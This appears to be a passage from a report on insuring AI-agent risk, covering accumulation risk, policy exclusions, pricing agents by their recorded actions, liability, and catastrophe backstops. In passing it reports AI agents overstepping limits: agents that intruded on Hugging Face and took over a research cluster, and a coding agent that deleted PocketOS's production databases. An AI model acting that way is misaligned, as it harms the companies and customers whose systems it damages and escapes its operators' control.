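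Companies can easily underestimate the value of testing a backup. Suppose an outage costs a company $10 million a day and lasts 20 days without a working backup, but only 3 days with one. A backup that is certain to work cuts the loss from $200 million to $30 million. If there is a 10% chance that it won't work, the expected loss is $47 million. A yearly test that removes that doubt saves $17 million per outage on average, so the company can see that the test is cheap without knowing how likely an attack is.

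Investigators also need suitable tools ready in advance. The Record reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions after commercial models refused to help the company. Other companies could arrange such access before they need it.

Sharing information can shorten an incident involving more than one company. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17 but didn't connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents until July 20. One clue was the name of an OpenAI server, which Hugging Face had found in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on July 17 and the companies had compared findings, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before its agents took over the research cluster on July 19.

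The law does little to encourage companies to share information about attacks with each other. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* says the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, and that even a reportable incident requires little more than a summary. A summary sent to a state agency weeks later can help regulators notice a pattern, but not help another company block an attack in progress. Blocking one requires companies to exchange technical details within hours, including those of near misses that no law requires them to report.

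## Who bears the loss, and can it be insured?

The companies and people harmed by a cyber incident bear most of the cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. Consistent with that range, insurers collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums worldwide, which is 4% of the roughly $400 billion that cybercrime costs individuals and businesses. Losses from a single $100 billion attack would exceed six years of those premiums.

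### Why one shared flaw breaks the pricing

Insurers price ordinary risks by pooling them. Suppose 1,000 firms each buy $1 million of cover from one insurer, and each has a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs that much. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. It will get between 4 and 16 claims in about 96% of years, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If it charges each firm $15,000 a year, it has $5 million left after paying claims in an average year to cover expenses, profit and bad years.

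Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same software, and the 1% is the chance that someone exploits a flaw in it at every firm at once. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer gets no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a thousand claims in the other, totaling $1 billion. At $15 million a year in premiums, the insurer would need 67 years to collect that much. This is accumulation risk, the danger that one event will cause losses for many insured parties at once.

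To be sure it can pay claims, the insurer needs about $1 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $80 million a year, or eight times the expected claims. The premium rises from $15,000 to at least $90,000, and many firms would rather go without cover.

Signing up more firms doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show why in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Let *q* be the annual chance of a shared failure, *S* the average loss per firm when one happens, and *I* the average loss per firm in an ordinary year. As the number of firms grows, the variance of the average loss per firm approaches

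*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

When *q* is 1%, *S* is $1 million and *I* is $10,000, the standard deviation, which measures how much the average varies from year to year, levels off at about $98,500 per firm as more firms are added. If the risks were unrelated, it would keep falling, to about $3,100 with 1,000 firms and $310 with 100,000.

AI agents add to this problem because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model could therefore affect thousands of policyholders. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which take on part of the insurers' risk in return. Reinsurance works well for earthquakes, which strike one region at a time, but a worm can reach policyholders on every continent in a day.

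### How insurers treat agents in 2026

Insurers have started asking about agents before they sell a policy. Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports three questions from CyberCube, which models cyber risk: whether agents have only the access they need, whether anything checks high-impact actions before an agent takes them, and whether the applicant can detect and respond to abnormal behavior. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests also asking whether a named person is accountable for each agent.

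Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, may overestimate how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed it adequately, yet only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. Lloyd's underwriters may be good at picking careful customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

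Insurers haven't priced most of this risk. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to agents was in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. Some insurers are now adding exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes standard wording for general liability policies, published in January 2026, that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley goes further, with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI. Such broad wording could backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

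It is unclear how far these exclusions have spread. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to help underwriters price AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording. Both can be right, since many of the new exclusions apply to liability policies, not cyber policies. Some insurers are discussing a cyber exclusion for cases where one AI model causes losses at many organizations, the kind of event most likely to become severe.

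An older exclusion, for state-sponsored attacks, could matter more. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says cyber policies now widely include it. States were behind both big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, so a similar attack today might leave many victims with no insurance payout.

Other insurers are selling cover specifically for AI. Cowbell plans to offer a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is designed for losses caused when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and it may cover misdirected payments and runaway usage bills.

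### Is an agent's mistake a cyber event?

Most cyber policies pay when a security event, such as unauthorized access, causes a loss. But an agent can do serious damage with access its owner gave it. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a security event. If they do, and the company's liability policy excludes AI, neither policy will pay.

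After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the answer depends on who is claiming. This table summarizes Stewarts' analysis:

| Who has the loss | Policy that might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company the agent attacked | Its own cyber policy | Few, unless the policy has an AI or state-attack exclusion that applies |
| The company running the agent | Professional or general liability policy | Claimants usually have to show that the company did something wrong |
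| Customers and others in the supply chain | Their own cyber policies | The policy must cover disruption that starts at another company |
| Directors of the company running the agent | Directors' liability policy | Exclusions for AI or for deliberate acts |

The payout also depends on whether thousands of agent actions count as one event or many. Suppose an agent damages 40 clients' systems at a cost of $500,000 each, and its operator's policy pays up to $10 million per event after the operator covers the first $1 million. The insurer pays $10 million if the damage counts as one event, but nothing if it counts as 40, because each loss is below $1 million.

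### Pricing agents by their recorded actions

Two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, so charging the same premium for both would be unfair to careful customers. Xu and colleagues propose basing the premium on records of what each agent does. Their software sorts an agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing and deleting, and scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, and three other factors. An action that only reads data gets an overall score of zero, however it scores on those five factors. The software then combines the result with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

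Suppose a job has a 0.1% chance of causing a $450,000 loss, the customer pays the first $50,000 and a tenth of the rest, and there is a 90% chance that the loss can be attributed to the agent. The expected claim is 0.1% × 90% × 90% × $400,000, or $324.

In a simulation of 25,000 jobs, this method cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569. Under a flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. But the researchers based the simulated losses on their assumptions, so the result mainly shows how unfair a flat price could be. On 5,000 records of real coding work, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. There are no real insurance claims to test it on yet.

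In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) proposes pricing each action before the agent takes it. The agent starts with a risk budget, and each risky action uses some of it. If a large refund would use $400 of the budget and only $300 remains, the software drafts the refund for a person to approve. In a live test with a real database, the system prevented losses from all three models at low budgets, but this is less impressive because low budgets block most risky actions. The budget needed to allow half of the risky actions varied 22-fold across four test settings, so an insurer would have to set the budget separately for each kind of work.

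Both methods could help with ordinary mistakes, but neither removes accumulation risk. Xu and colleagues say insurers would also need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support.

### What developers and deployers owe

AI developers often disclaim liability for indirect losses, such as lost sales. Suppose a contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which are $200,000, and the developer's agent causes a $20 million loss. The customer bears the other $19.8 million unless it has insurance or a court sets the limit aside.

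Someone who never signed the contract can still sue, but Stewarts thinks that showing an agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. Records of who ignored which alert could therefore be decisive evidence. There are few precedents. Air Canada had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot invented, but that case concerned one customer's refund and is a poor guide to how courts would treat a billion-dollar attack on third parties.

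Even when a company is clearly liable, victims can recover from it only what it can pay. If a company with $500 million in assets causes $10 billion in damage, those assets can cover at most 5% of it. If a criminal gang directed the agent, victims may have nobody to collect from.

### Covering a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest several other sources of money.

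The companies that develop the most capable models could form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual gave discounts to operators that did well in the inspections. Serious incidents then fell sharply. This is good evidence that companies sharing a loss have reason to police each other, although regulation and technology also changed. But an AI mutual would have fewer members, and one attack might hit several of them.

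Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who might put $500 million into a fund and receive interest on it. If a defined event occurs, the insurer gets the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether investors will pay, because the money is already in the fund. But it would take 200 such bonds to cover a $100 billion loss. Defining the event is also difficult when estimates of NotPetya's cost still range from $2.6 billion to about $17 billion.

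Trout and colleagues think governments would have to provide most of the money for the largest losses. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects stalled until the government intervened. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars in output over five years if insurers, businesses and investors all pulled back from AI. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it is a reason to arrange support in advance.

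A government backstop could reward carelessness. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a safeguard, which would raise the chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The extra expected loss is $10 million, so a developer that had to cover the whole loss would keep the safeguard. If the government pays all losses above $1 billion, the developer's share of the extra expected loss is only $1 million, and skipping the safeguard saves it money.

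Making the developer pay 20% of losses above $1 billion would raise its share to $2.8 million, which still isn't enough. It would have to pay about 45% of those losses, and few companies could afford that after a $10 billion loss. A government would therefore do better to require specific safeguards as a condition of support. The problem would remain without a backstop, because a developer that can go bankrupt already leaves others to pay for the largest losses.

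### What the Bank of England has tested

In 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a three-week simulated crisis for 25 insurers, including the Lloyd's market. It combined a financial crash, a ransomware attack on manufacturers and several natural disasters. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that none fell below its required capital. The crash did the most financial damage, cutting the insurers' combined capital from 183% to 158% of the requirement.

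Reinsurance reduced the insurers' losses by about 72% across the insured events, so the result depends heavily on reinsurers paying promptly. The ransomware attack caused fairly modest losses before reinsurance, but the losses that remained after it were similar to those from the natural disasters. Reinsurers therefore seem to have covered a smaller share of the cyber losses.

The insurers' estimates of those losses varied considerably and relied heavily on judgment. Several insurers had trouble finding out which technology suppliers their customers depended on. Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response* describes an earlier exercise that also found gaps in cyber modeling, along with ambiguous policy wording.

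The test covered one ransomware attack, mainly on one industry, so it provides little evidence about a worm that hits every industry at once. The regulator has no plans to repeat the test before 2029, and by then the agents that insurers cover will probably be very different. The Bank is also considering a stress test of AI's effects on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, has said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", as Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports.

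### Do insurance prices show how likely a severe incident is?

Insurance prices can be informative because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Nuclear insurers once estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a US government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout and colleagues say a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

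Cyber premiums are much harder to interpret. In the example of 1,000 firms with a shared flaw, the chance of a claim is 1%, but a $90,000 premium for $1 million of cover seems to imply 9%. The extra $80,000 pays for capital. Competition also affects prices. Premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in ransomware, partly because insurers had been competing too hard to insist on better security.

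Premiums also understate the risk of severe incidents for other reasons. A policy that excludes state-sponsored attacks has no reason to cost more when those attacks become more likely. Under a policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether the customer loses $10 million or $10 billion. Uninsured losses, which make up at least 90% of cyber losses, don't affect premiums.

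Cheap cyber insurance is very weak evidence that a severe incident is unlikely. Exclusions are also weak evidence that one is likely, because an insurer has good reason to exclude a $100 billion loss that could bankrupt it, even if the chance is only 0.1%. Premiums are more useful for comparing ordinary risks. For example, if insurers that have paid many claims give a discount for tested backups, the backups probably reduce losses.

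A catastrophe bond tied to a specific event would be better evidence of how likely that event is. If investors accepted an extra 6% a year to risk losing their whole investment in a $10 billion cyberattack, they would probably think the annual chance was below 6%, since they would want to earn more than their expected loss. But they would be relying on much the same short record of incidents as everyone else.
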